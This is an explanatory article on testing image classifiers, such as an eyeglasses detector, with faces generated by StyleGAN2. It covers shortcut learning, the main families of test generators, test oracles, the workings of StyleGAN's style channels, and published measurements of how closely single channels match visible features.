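# Testing image classifiers with StyleGAN's style space: single-feature changes and their limits

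## Why test an image classifier with generated images?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a dog breed, or "glasses" or "no glasses". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct labels it returns on a test set of photographs not used in training. Since about 2020, some software testers and vision researchers have also tested classifiers on images made to order with a generative model, a network that produces new images. One such model is StyleGAN. Testers can change its internal controls one at a time, hoping that each control alters one visible thing in the picture.

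A detector of eyeglasses is a convenient case, because anyone can check the right answer. For each face the detector computes a single number, the logit, which is its raw score for "glasses" before any conversion to a probability. If the logit is positive the detector answers "glasses", and if it is negative, "no glasses". A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%, a logit of 0 to exactly 50%. The images whose logit is zero make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. (A classifier with many classes computes one logit per class and picks the largest, so its boundaries lie where the top two tie.)

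Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, examined two glasses detectors of different design. On the test photographs of CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the detectors had similar accuracy, with 99.70% for the first and 99.17% for the second. But when the team altered generated faces and watched the logits, the first detector was sensitive to features such as eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to face width and lighting. Accuracy could not reveal this difference because it only records whether the sign of the logit was right on each photograph in the set. It doesn't show what in the face produced the score, or how the detector handles kinds of faces that the set lacks.

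### What a fixed test set leaves open

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set drawn at random from the same pool of images contains the same regularities, so all three rules pass it, and adding more images from that pool would not distinguish them. The network did no better than guessing on images that broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned to use location.

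Geirhos and colleagues use the term shortcut for a rule of this kind, which performs well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning means learning such a rule instead of the intended one. In one of their examples, a classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that a classifier can fit most of its training images correctly and confidently with the shortcut alone. The error on those images then levels off near its minimum, and because error drives further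 learning, there is little pressure left to learn the intended features. The network instead memorises the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut on purpose. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers added a small patch to some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and trained classifiers on the result. They then put the same patch on test pictures of ships. Classifiers trained with a larger share of patched dogs did worse on patched ships and on dogs without the patch. The experiment shows the effect clearly, but the researchers knew what to test because they had added the patch. Someone testing a finished glasses detector does not know whether it relies on eyebrows, sunlight or scarves, and needs images in which each of these varies.

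### Three ways to make a new test image

More photographs would help, but they are expensive to collect, and someone has to label them. Images made of random pixels are easy to generate but useless as tests, because practically all of them look like static. A test generator therefore has to produce images that a person can recognize, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort the existing tools into three families by what they change.

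The oldest approach changes pixels. The tool DeepXplore takes a photograph with a known label and brightens it, covers part of it with a small patch or alters random squares. Another tool, DLFuzz, adds faint noise. The tester controls the size of the change and stays close to the original picture, but cannot control features a person would name, such as the thickness of a face's eyebrows. Riccio and Tonella consider these tools better suited to security testing, where an attacker might doctor the image, than to finding out how a classifier behaves in ordinary use.

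The second family changes a hand-built model of the input. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its curves, and turns the drawing back into pixels. The tester controls the shape of a stroke directly and can forbid shapes that nobody would write by hand. However, somebody must first write the model, which is manageable for digits. Riccio and Tonella found no workable equivalent for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and left DeepJanus out of that part of their study.

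The third family lets a generative model learn what the images look like. Such a model makes each image from a vector, a list of numbers, and the space of all these vectors is its latent space. A tester changes the numbers and lets the model draw the result, so that even a large move usually ends in something that resembles a real image. Three types of model are in common use:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short latent vector while the other rebuilds the image from it.
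- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random vectors into images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing.
- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, having learned to reverse the gradual addition of noise to training images.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes SINVAD, a method that searches a latent space for test images. It encodes a known image, the seed, with a VAE, adds random numbers to the latent vector, decodes the result and runs the classifier on the new image. In the version that looks for boundary cases, a genetic algorithm discards every candidate whose predicted class is unchanged and favours those closest to the seed among the rest. Repeating this many times yields images near the decision boundary.

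*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a newer tool that does not use a search. LATTE encodes the seed, picks an image of another class as an "anchor", and moves the seed's latent code part of the way towards the anchor's in a single jump. Duan and colleagues divided the line between the two codes into ten steps and stopped at the fifth, because beyond it the images started to look like the anchor. On one classifier of handwritten digits, LATTE produced 2,982 changed predictions, compared with 322 for SINVAD with the same seeds and budget.

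Those 2,982 cases may not all be mistakes. To count mistakes, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a classifier's response is a failure. For a labelled photograph, the tester compares the response with the label. A generated image has no label of its own, so most tools give it the label of its seed, assuming that the change was too small to matter. Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, without claiming that it is definitely an error.

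Riccio and Tonella tested the assumption. They ran five tools on classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and of house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN), then asked people what the resulting images showed. The starting label was always 5, and every image had made the classifier answer something else. Among the images that both assessors accepted as a digit, the following shares still showed a 5.

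| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 92% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 99% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | vector drawing of the digit | 93% | 9% |
| SINVAD | latent vector of a VAE | 58% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a GAN's generator | 54% | 46% |

These are samples of 100 images per tool and dataset, with two assessors for each image, so small gaps mean little, but the gap for SINVAD, at 9%, is large. Its house numbers looked real, and people accepted 90% of them as valid, but most no longer showed a 5, so a classifier that stopped labelling them "5" was correct. Kang and colleagues themselves explain the pattern: if a search cannot leave the space of realistic images, the way to confuse a decent classifier is to produce an image that really is ambiguous. They counted this as a success in their own study, where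 more than 500 human evaluators took part. People found SINVAD's digits and letters harder to assign to one class than images from two pixel-based attacks, though the effect was only small to medium. Ambiguous images are useful for exploring a classifier's decision boundaries, but they are false alarms for someone who wants to report a bug.

Better generators produce fewer images that lose their intended label, but they still produce some. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using the same search. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two step sizes, 69% of the diffusion model's valid images kept their label, against 23% for the GAN. On ImageNet's teddy bears, the diffusion model's figure was 56%.

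### Changing one thing at a time

Even when a generated face still matches its label and the classifier gets it wrong, the tester does not know why. A search through latent space can change the lighting, pose and hair before it finds a failure. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier generators for uncovering failures without showing which change was responsible. Collected photographs have a similar problem. Sunglasses tend to appear with sunshine, hats and squinting, so a detector that does badly on outdoor portraits might be reacting to any of them.

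In a controlled comparison, the tester gives the classifier two images that differ in only one feature, meaning a visible property that a person can name. If the output changes, that feature must be the cause, since nothing else differs. A trained classifier normally returns the same logit each time for the same image, so one pair is enough to show the feature's effect for that face. Testing whether the effect holds for other faces takes more pairs.

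*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) applied this to two gender classifiers. The researchers used a GAN to produce grids of matched faces, which they call transects. For example, hair length might change along one side of a grid and skin tone along the other, while the rest of the face is meant to stay the same. Human annotators labeled the faces so that the researchers could test whether hair length, skin tone or the two together caused the classifiers' errors. The grids were also considerably better balanced across the main attributes than found photographs, and the experimental method could change the conclusions drawn about a classifier's bias.

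Whether the glasses detector passes a test on such a pair can depend on the oracle. Suppose the detector gives a generated face with glasses a logit of 2.0, and the logit drops to 0.5 when the tester thickens the eyebrows and leaves the glasses alone. The detector still answers "glasses", with a probability of about 62%. It passes under an oracle that compares only the predicted classes, but fails under one that allows the logit to move by no more than 1. If still thicker eyebrows push the logit to −0.3, the face has crossed the decision boundary and the detector fails under both oracles. If the tester instead removes the glasses and the logit falls to −3, neither oracle should report a failure, because the correct answer has changed too.

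So the oracle has to consider which kind of feature changed. Glasses are a task-relevant feature here because changing them can change the correct label. Eyebrows are irrelevant to the label, so if they affect the detector's output, they are a spurious feature. The numbers above are invented, but Chen and colleagues show generated faces on which changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight did lower a glasses classifier's confidence, sometimes enough to flip its answer.

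This reasoning assumes that the two images differ in only one feature. Chen and colleagues include this single-feature assumption in their definitions, which refer to images x and x′ that "differ only in feature" φ. A generator does not satisfy it automatically. For example, the control that thickens the eyebrows might also thin the frames of the glasses a little. The logit would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 exactly as before, but the detector may now be responding to the thinner frames, which are part of what it is meant to detect. The verdict "relies on eyebrows" would then be wrong, and a developer could not tell this from the two logits. A developer who believed the verdict would collect faces with thick eyebrows and leave the detector's actual weakness, thin frames, uncorrected.

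A hand-built vector model nearly satisfies the assumption by design, because moving one control point moves one part of a stroke, but no such model of the human face produces images that pass for photographs. A conventional GAN produces convincing images, but changing one number in its latent space can change the hair, age and background together. Chen and colleagues chose StyleGAN because its controls are better separated.

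## How does StyleGAN build an image from style channels?

In a conventional GAN, the latent vector enters the generator at the first layer, and each later layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN instead starts every image from the same small block of numbers, and the latent vector acts on each layer separately, making some of that layer's signals stronger and others weaker. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) redesigned this step and released the result as StyleGAN2, which Chen and colleagues used to test their glasses detectors.

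### Training without labels

StyleGAN learns only from photographs. To generate faces, it trains on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits, each 1024 by 1024 pixels, that the 2018 team collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator so that its output, a number between 0 and 1, rises for photographs and falls for generated images. The second adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output for generated images rises.

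The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes the simplest version of this as a zero-sum game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss. Ideally, the game settles when the generated images have the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold for neural networks, so a real generator may never reach that point. The full-size StyleGAN2 face model trained for nine days on eight graphics processors, during which its discriminator processed 25 million images.

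This procedure doesn't refer to glasses, eyebrows or any other feature. A style channel may come to control eyebrows as a by-product of learning to draw convincing faces, but a tester has to discover this afterwards. Once training ends, the tester no longer needs the discriminator. The generator's weights stay fixed, and only its inputs change.

### From a random vector to the styles

To make one face, StyleGAN first draws z, a vector of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution. The space of these vectors is called Z. The mapping network, a stack of eight fully connected layers, then converts z into w, another vector of 512 numbers, in a space called W.

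The vector w has the same length as z and contains no new information, but the conversion can make attributes easier to change separately. Karras and colleagues illustrate this with a training set that includes no long-haired men. Random draws from Z must reproduce the mix of faces in the training set, so no region of Z can be left for long-haired men. The generator then has to bend the directions for "more masculine" and "longer hair" around the gap, and a straight move along one of them can drift into the other. The vectors w do not have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues found that a flat boundary through W separated faces with and without a given attribute more cleanly than one through the Z of a conventional generator.

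The vector w does not enter the image directly either. Each layer of the synthesis network, the part that draws the picture, has its own learned affine transformation, which multiplies w by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

s = Mw + b

Training determines M and b for each layer. The vector s is that layer's style vector, and each of its entries is one style channel. The layer has one style channel for each feature map it receives. A feature map is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly some pattern is present at each position in the image. The style vectors of all the layers together make up a point in style space, S.

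### From the styles to pixels

The synthesis network of StyleGAN2 starts from the same 512 feature maps for every image, each a 4 by 4 grid of numbers. It applies one convolution at this size, then doubles the resolution eight times, up to 1024 by 1024, with two convolutions at each new size. A convolution computes each value of an output map as a weighted sum of the values in a small neighbourhood of every input map. After each convolution, the network adds noise and a constant to the result and shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size.

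At each of the nine resolutions, another small convolution, called "tRGB", turns the current feature maps into a red, green and blue image. The network enlarges these nine colour images to full size and adds them up to make the finished face. (The original StyleGAN converted only its last layer to colour.) Because the picture is a sum, Karras and colleagues could measure how much each resolution contributed. They found that their first version was effectively drawing a 512-pixel image and sharpening it, so they doubled the number of feature maps in the layers from 64 by 64 upwards. The number of style channels therefore depends on how many feature maps the designers gave each layer, and has no direct connection with how many features a face has.

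Noise is a second source of variation, separate from the styles. Each convolution has its own noise image, with an independent random number for every pixel, and the network learns how strongly to add it. In the original StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues drew 100 different sets of noise for the same face and recorded how much each pixel varied. The hair, outlines and parts of the background changed most, with some change in the eye reflections, while pose and identity stayed the same. Without any noise, the faces had a featureless, painted look. In a model trained on cats, the noise also affected the position of the paws. A matched pair therefore needs the same noise in both images, or details such as individual hairs and bits of background will differ too.

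### How a style changes a layer

The original StyleGAN applied its styles by adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. After each convolution it took every feature map x, subtracted the map's mean, divided by its standard deviation, and then applied a scale and a shift from the style vector:

AdaIN(x) = scale × (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + shift

Each map therefore had two style numbers in this version. The normalisation removes the overall level that earlier layers gave the map, so a style controls only one convolution before the next AdaIN step overrides it. Karras and colleagues say this is why changing a subset of the styles can be expected to affect only certain aspects of the image.

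AdaIN also left a flaw in most StyleGAN images, a blob resembling a water droplet. Even when the blob was hard to see in the image, it was present in the feature maps from the 64 by 64 layers onwards. Karras and colleagues suspected AdaIN's normalisation, which discards information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. A sharp spike dominates a map's mean and standard deviation, so its size sets the level of everything else in the map after normalisation. By creating a spike, the generator could preserve information about signal strength that AdaIN would otherwise have removed. The droplets disappeared when they removed the normalisation, which supports this explanation.

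But some correction has to remain, because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and later layers could not make sense of signals at such levels. StyleGAN2 corrects the convolution's weights and leaves the maps themselves alone. Let aᵢⱼₖ be the weight with which position k in the neighbourhood of input map i enters output map j, and let sᵢ be the style channel of input map i. The first step, modulation, multiplies each weight by its input's style:

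a′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ × aᵢⱼₖ

The second step, demodulation, divides the weights that feed each output map by the root of their summed squares:

a″ᵢⱼₖ = a′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σ(a′ᵢⱼₖ)² + ε)

The sum runs over all input maps i and all positions k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor is based on the assumption that the inputs are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The output then has a standard deviation equal to the root of the summed squared weights, and dividing by that root brings it back to 1. StyleGAN2 thus corrects for the standard deviation expected from the styles without measuring the actual maps, and this was enough to remove the droplets.

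A layer with two input maps, one output map and both weights equal to 1 shows what the two steps do together.

| Styles | Weights after modulation | Divisor | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 and 0.707 |
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3.162 | 0.949 and 0.316 |
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 4.243 | 0.707 and 0.707 |

Tripling the first style raises the first map's effective weight by only about a third, from 0.707 to 0.949. The second map's weight falls by more than half, although its style is unchanged. At a pixel where the first map is 0 and the second is 4, the output drops from 2.83 to 1.26, even though the map whose style changed contributes nothing there. Tripling both styles has no effect, because after the division the weights depend only on the ratios between the styles.

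The coupling is weaker in a layer of realistic width. With 512 input maps of equal weight and all styles at 1, tripling one style lowers the effective weights of the other 511 by less than 1%. Raising it from 1 to 11, a step of the size Chen and colleagues use in their tests, lowers them by 10%. Trained weights are unequal, so the reduction is larger in output maps that give the changed channel a large weight and smaller in the rest.

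The original StyleGAN also had this coupling, because a stronger input raised the standard deviation by which the next normalisation divided. *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (2020) argues that demodulation may keep the generator from separating features well, and proposes a different way of modifying the weights. StyleGAN2 modulates the tRGB convolutions without demodulating them, so changing one of their styles does not change the effective weights for the others.

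### Counting the channels

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted the style channels of the 1024 by 1024 model layer by layer. Most early layers take in 512 feature maps, and the number falls to 32 in the later ones. The 17 main convolutions have 6,048 style channels and the nine tRGB convolutions have 3,040, for a total of 9,088. Lower-resolution models have fewer. The 512 by 384 car model in the paper has 5,952 channels acting on feature maps, and the 128 by 128 bedroom model has 5,376.

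The 3,040 tRGB channels are of limited use for changing a single feature. When Wu and colleagues added large random perturbations to them, the image's colours changed but its shapes and facial features did not. They found no tRGB channel that affected only one region, such as the hair or the mouth.

They also compared S with W+, which gives each layer its own w. Researchers use W+ to combine layers from different images and to find the latent code that best reproduces a given photograph. All four spaces feed the same synthesis network, but changing a single number affects much more of the image in some spaces than in others.

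| Space | Numbers per image | What one number directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | the whole of w, through the mapping network |
| W | 512 | the styles of every layer |
| W+ | 9,216 (18 × 512) | the styles of one layer |
| S | 9,088 | the scale of one feature map in one layer |

W and S differ because of the affine transformations between them. If a tester raises the fifth entry of w by 0.1, every style channel in every layer moves by 0.1 times the fifth number in its row of the matrix M, so all 9,088 channels shift unless some of those numbers are zero. A tester who works in S computes the styles once and then overwrites a single entry, leaving the other 9,087 unchanged. Single entries in W and W+ usually change several attributes at once, which Wu and colleagues attribute to each entry affecting many channels.

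The changed style multiplies its feature map by the same factor everywhere in the image. The visible change can still be local, because scaling matters only where the map's values are large. If they are large only around the eyes, the picture changes there first. The convolution then mixes the rescaled map into up to 512 others, which all later layers build on. One changed scale factor can therefore affect other parts of the face, even without the coupling through demodulation.

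A single w determines all 9,088 styles, so the combinations that arise in ordinary use lie on a surface of at most 512 dimensions within style space. Changing one channel by itself usually produces a combination outside that surface, which no w could have produced. Training only partly prepares the network for this. For a large share of the training images, the program uses two vectors w, one for the layers up to a random point and the other for the layers after it, so the network learns to handle neighbouring layers whose styles do not match. But within any one layer, all the styles still come from the same w.

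Step sizes are also harder to interpret in S than in W. StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty that encourages a step of fixed length in W to change the image by a fixed amount, regardless of starting point and direction. On faces, a measure of how abruptly the image changes along small steps fell from 212 in the original StyleGAN to 145 in the full-size StyleGAN2. The penalty does not put individual style channels on a common scale, so equal steps in two channels can change the image by quite different amounts. When Wu and colleagues perturbed the tRGB channels, they measured each step in standard deviations of that channel.

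### Coarse, middle and fine layers

Each layer has its own styles, so swapping the styles of some layers between two images shows what those layers control. Karras and colleagues generated a face A and a face B, then made a new face using B's styles in some layers and A's in the rest. When they copied B's styles in the coarsest layers, the new face had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses, but kept A's colours and finer facial features. Copying the middle layers' styles transferred B's smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, but kept A's pose and glasses. The finest layers' styles mainly transferred the colour scheme and small-scale texture. They saw a similar order in a model trained on bedrooms.

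| Layers | Channels on feature maps | Channels on RGB | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (4 and 8 pixels wide) | 1,536 | 1,024 | pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses | camera viewpoint |
| Middle (16 and 32) | 2,048 | 1,024 | smaller facial features, hairstyle, eyes open or closed | choice of furniture |
| Fine (64 to 1024) | 2,464 | 992 | colours, fine texture | colours, small details of materials |

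The channel numbers are for the StyleGAN2 face model, while the exchanges used the original StyleGAN. The network forms coarse features before fine ones because its early layers work at low resolution. One cell of a 4 by 4 feature map corresponds to a patch of 256 by 256 pixels in the finished face, which is far too large to place a wrinkle but suitable for outlining a head. The earlier layers have determined where the head is by the time the network works at 512 or 1024 pixels, so the later layers mostly add surface detail.

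For the glasses detector, this means that channels that add or remove glasses should mostly be in the coarse layers, while channels for skin tone or the colour of the light should mostly be in the fine layers. This is only a rough guide. Hairstyle, for example, appears in both the coarse and middle rows, so changing it may involve channels at several depths.

The layers are also less separate than the table suggests. In the original StyleGAN, the teeth could stay aligned with the camera while the head turned. Karras and colleagues traced this to training the small layers first and gradually adding larger ones, a method they abandoned for StyleGAN2. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, found that fur and other fine details in StyleGAN2 images still stuck to fixed pixel positions when the object beneath them moved. Such details should take their position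 from the coarse layers, but the network also picks up positional cues from the image borders, the noise inputs and the way it handles pixel grids. StyleGAN3 was designed to eliminate these cues. In StyleGAN2, turning a head slightly through a coarse channel may therefore also change how the texture lies on the face, and a classifier sensitive to texture could respond to that change.

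## How closely does one style channel match one visible feature?

Chen and colleagues cite S's disentanglement score of 0.75, against 0.54 for W, as their reason for working in S. Both figures come from the 2020 study in which Wu and colleagues counted the style channels, which is still the main source of measurements of how well channels match features. Wu and colleagues measured this match in several ways, and the 0.75 came from the method least like what a tester does.

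### Scoring a latent space

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the scoring method in 2018. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) describe it as training a fairly simple model, the probe, to predict each attribute from the latent vector, then checking which entries of the vector the probe relied on. This gives an importance Rᵢⱼ for every entry i and attribute j, scaled so that the importances for each attribute add up to 1.

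To score entry i for disentanglement, divide its importances by their sum. The resulting shares pᵢⱼ show how the entry's influence is spread over the K attributes:

Dᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ / log K, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

H is the entropy, a measure of spread. An entry scores 1 if it matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each entry's total importance, so entries that the probe doesn't use have no effect. Completeness applies the same formula to how each attribute's importance is spread over all the entries, and averages over the attributes. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe's predictions.

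An invented case with four channels and two attributes shows how the first two scores can differ.

| Channel | Importance for glasses | Importance for grey hair | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Overall disentanglement is 0.31, because channel 1 has most of the weight and is important for both attributes. Completeness is 0.75, the average of 1 for glasses, which depend on a single channel, and 0.5 for grey hair, which depends equally on two of the four channels. A tester who used channel 1 to add glasses would probably change the hair as well.

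Informativeness does not measure how well the attributes are separated. Eastwood and colleagues describe a vector in which every entry is an equal mixture of all the attributes. A linear probe can recover each attribute perfectly, but the vector's disentanglement score is 0.

### The scores for faces

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 random faces with the StyleGAN2 face model and kept the vectors z, w and s for each. Forty classifiers, one for each CelebA attribute, then labelled the faces. Some attributes, such as baldness, were rare, so the team kept the 31 for which more than 5% of the faces were positive and more than 5% negative. For each attribute, they used only the faces with the highest 2% and lowest 2% of logits, because the classifiers are least reliable in between. That left 20,000 faces per attribute, half for training the probe and half for testing it.

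A disentanglement score is easier to read when converted to a number of attributes, n. With 31 attributes, a channel that mattered equally for n of them would score 1 − log n / log 31. A completeness score converts in the same way to a number of entries, with the total number of entries in place of 31.

| Space | Disentanglement | As if each entry served | Completeness | As if each attribute used | Informativeness |
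|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 10.7 attributes | 0.21 | 138 entries | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 4.9 attributes | 0.57 | 15 entries | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 2.4 attributes | 0.87 | 3.3 entries | 0.99 |

So 0.75 describes a spread equivalent to between two and three attributes per channel, and only for the channels that the probe found useful. It does not mean that three quarters of the channels control a single attribute. The result is clearly better than W's, but it is still far from one feature per channel.

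The informativeness scores depend heavily on the probe. Z scores lower than S because the probe could not extract information about the face as easily from Z. Z cannot contain less of that information than S, since s is computed from z. Studies also use different probes. Eastwood and Williams used linear regression or random forests, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used gradient boosted trees.

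Wu and colleagues tested W+ in a separate experiment. For each face, they drew 18 unrelated vectors w, one per layer, and computed the styles from those. Disentanglement was 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S, and completeness was 0.64 for W+ and 0.81 for S. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because the mixed faces looked less natural and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. The disentanglement score for S dropped from 0.75 to 0.63 with the same generator, so the score depends on the set of images as well as on the space.

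A more basic problem for testers is that the probe predicts attributes from the styles of randomly drawn faces, without changing a channel and looking at the result. A face's styles all come from a single w, so many channels vary together, and a channel can predict glasses because it tends to vary with the channel that produces them. A tester instead changes one channel and holds the others fixed, and the rest of the study comes closer to this.

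### Where in the image a channel acts

For each of 1,000 generated images, Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map for every channel, which shows how strongly each part of the image would respond to a tiny change in that channel. A segmentation network divided the same image into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. To score a channel against a region of n cells, they took the n most responsive cells in the gradient map and counted how many fell inside the region. They then divided the count by the square of the region's size, which gives more weight to close matches with small regions, such as an ear. They called a channel "locally active" if the same region scored highest in most of the images, and at least twice as often as the next region.

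| Model | Channels on feature maps | Locally active | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | bed |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers. The large differences between the models suggest that results for faces don't carry over to other subjects. However, the team used a different segmentation network, with different regions, for cars and bedrooms, which may account for some of the gap. A channel that fails the test may still be a good control. For example, one that changed only the lighting would affect the whole picture and so could not be locally active.

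A channel that changes only one region of an image may still control several features. A channel confined to the eye region, for example, could alter both the eyelids and the frames of a pair of glasses, and the gradient map would show only where the image changed. Wu and colleagues therefore examined the most localised channels for nine regions of the portraits and judged which of them controlled something meaningful. They counted 62 of the 90 channels (69%) when they took the top ten per region, and 103 of 180 (57%) when they took the top twenty. Eyebrows had the most, with 19 out of 20, while eyes and ears had only 6 each. The team calls these counts subjective, and some of the channels they counted control similar things.

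### Channels for a named attribute

Someone testing a glasses detector would rather start from the attribute and look for its channel. Wu and colleagues tried this for 26 of the 40 CelebA attributes, leaving out those that were rare, subjective (such as "attractive") or neutral (such as "mouth slightly open"). For each attribute they took 1,000 generated faces that showed it strongly and calculated how far every channel lay from its average over all faces, in standard deviations. They ranked the channels by

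θ = |mean deviation| / standard deviation of the deviations

which is high when a channel is far from its average in nearly all of the examples. They then examined the top 30 channels by hand. This step matters, because θ by itself is again only a correlation.

Sixteen of the 26 attributes had at least one channel that controlled them without obvious side effects, and for 14 of those, the top-ranked channel did so. The other ten attributes are mostly entangled with other properties of the face, though the search by region had already found channels for two of them, arched and bushy eyebrows. Glasses have four channels, all in the 8-pixel-wide layers, which fits the earlier finding that the coarse layers control glasses.

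Only ten of the 16 successfully matched attributes have exactly one channel each. Wavy hair has five, and bangs have eight. Some channels also match more than one attribute. Black hair and blond hair share a channel, as one would expect if it controls how light the hair is, and bangs and a receding hairline share three. The channel for hats changes the size of the hat, and Wu and colleagues mark the one for earrings as entangled with gender.

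Other researchers have also found that few style channels matter for any given attribute, but that controlling the attribute can take several of them. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) ranked channels by gradients from attribute classifiers and linked only a tiny fraction of them to facial attributes. Some of its face edits change one channel, and others change several. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (2021) changes a few channels together with the feature maps they scale, instead of treating a single channel as the unit of control.

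### Side effects on other attributes

Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called attribute dependency to compare their single-channel edits with earlier methods. They start with faces that show the target attribute weakly or not at all, such as faces with little or no grey hair, and edit each one until the logit of the grey-hair classifier has moved by a set amount. They then record how far the logits for the other attributes have moved, divide each change by the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated faces, and take the average. A lower value means that the edit changes other attributes less. Every method has to produce the same change in the target, so none can score well just by making small edits.

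The two competing methods were GANSpace, which finds the directions in which the latent vectors vary most, and InterFaceGAN, which uses labelled faces to find a direction in W for each attribute. Both change many channels at once. An earlier paper from the InterFaceGAN group, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), reported that age and eyeglasses were entangled in StyleGAN. It found that W sometimes encodes attributes that are correlated in the training photographs as one coupled style.

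Wu and colleagues edited 3,000 faces for gender, grey hair and lipstick. Single-channel edits had lower attribute dependency, meaning they changed other attributes less, than InterFaceGAN or GANSpace edits for all three attributes and at every edit strength. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit visibly added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit visibly changed the lightness of the face. The single-channel edits also changed the person's identity least, as measured with a face recognition network.

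An average over 30 other attributes can hide a large side effect. If an edit moved one attribute by 1.5 standard deviations and left the rest unchanged, the average change would be only 0.05, but a classifier that relied on that attribute would react strongly. Wu and colleagues therefore also reported the largest attribute change for each face, and the single channels did better on this measure too.

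This comparison is better evidence for a tester than the 0.75, because it comes from changing channels and measuring what else changed. But it covers only three attributes, which the team could use because all three methods had a control for them. Each is also among the ten attributes with exactly one channel. The comparison leaves out glasses. It also only ranks the methods, so it shows that style channels have fewer side effects than the alternatives, but not that they have few enough for a test.

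### How much weight can 0.75 bear?

The disentanglement score depends on the 40 classifiers that labelled the faces, and these classifiers rely on shortcuts. Wu and colleagues show that their lipstick classifier typically detects lipstick on a woman but may miss it on a man, and that the grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on a woman. Attribute dependency therefore uses changes in the logit and ignores the logit's sign, but the disentanglement score makes no such adjustment. If the lipstick label partly reflects gender, a channel that affects only gender will seem to affect lipstick as well, and the score will be too low.

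Other errors push the score up. A side effect counts only if one of the 31 attributes covers it, and CelebA has no attribute for lighting, head pose or background. A channel that added glasses and darkened the whole picture could get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues found that one of their glasses detectors was sensitive to lighting, so a side effect like this could mislead a test. The score also leaves out the middle 96% of faces for each attribute, which would include many of the doubtful cases near a decision boundary.

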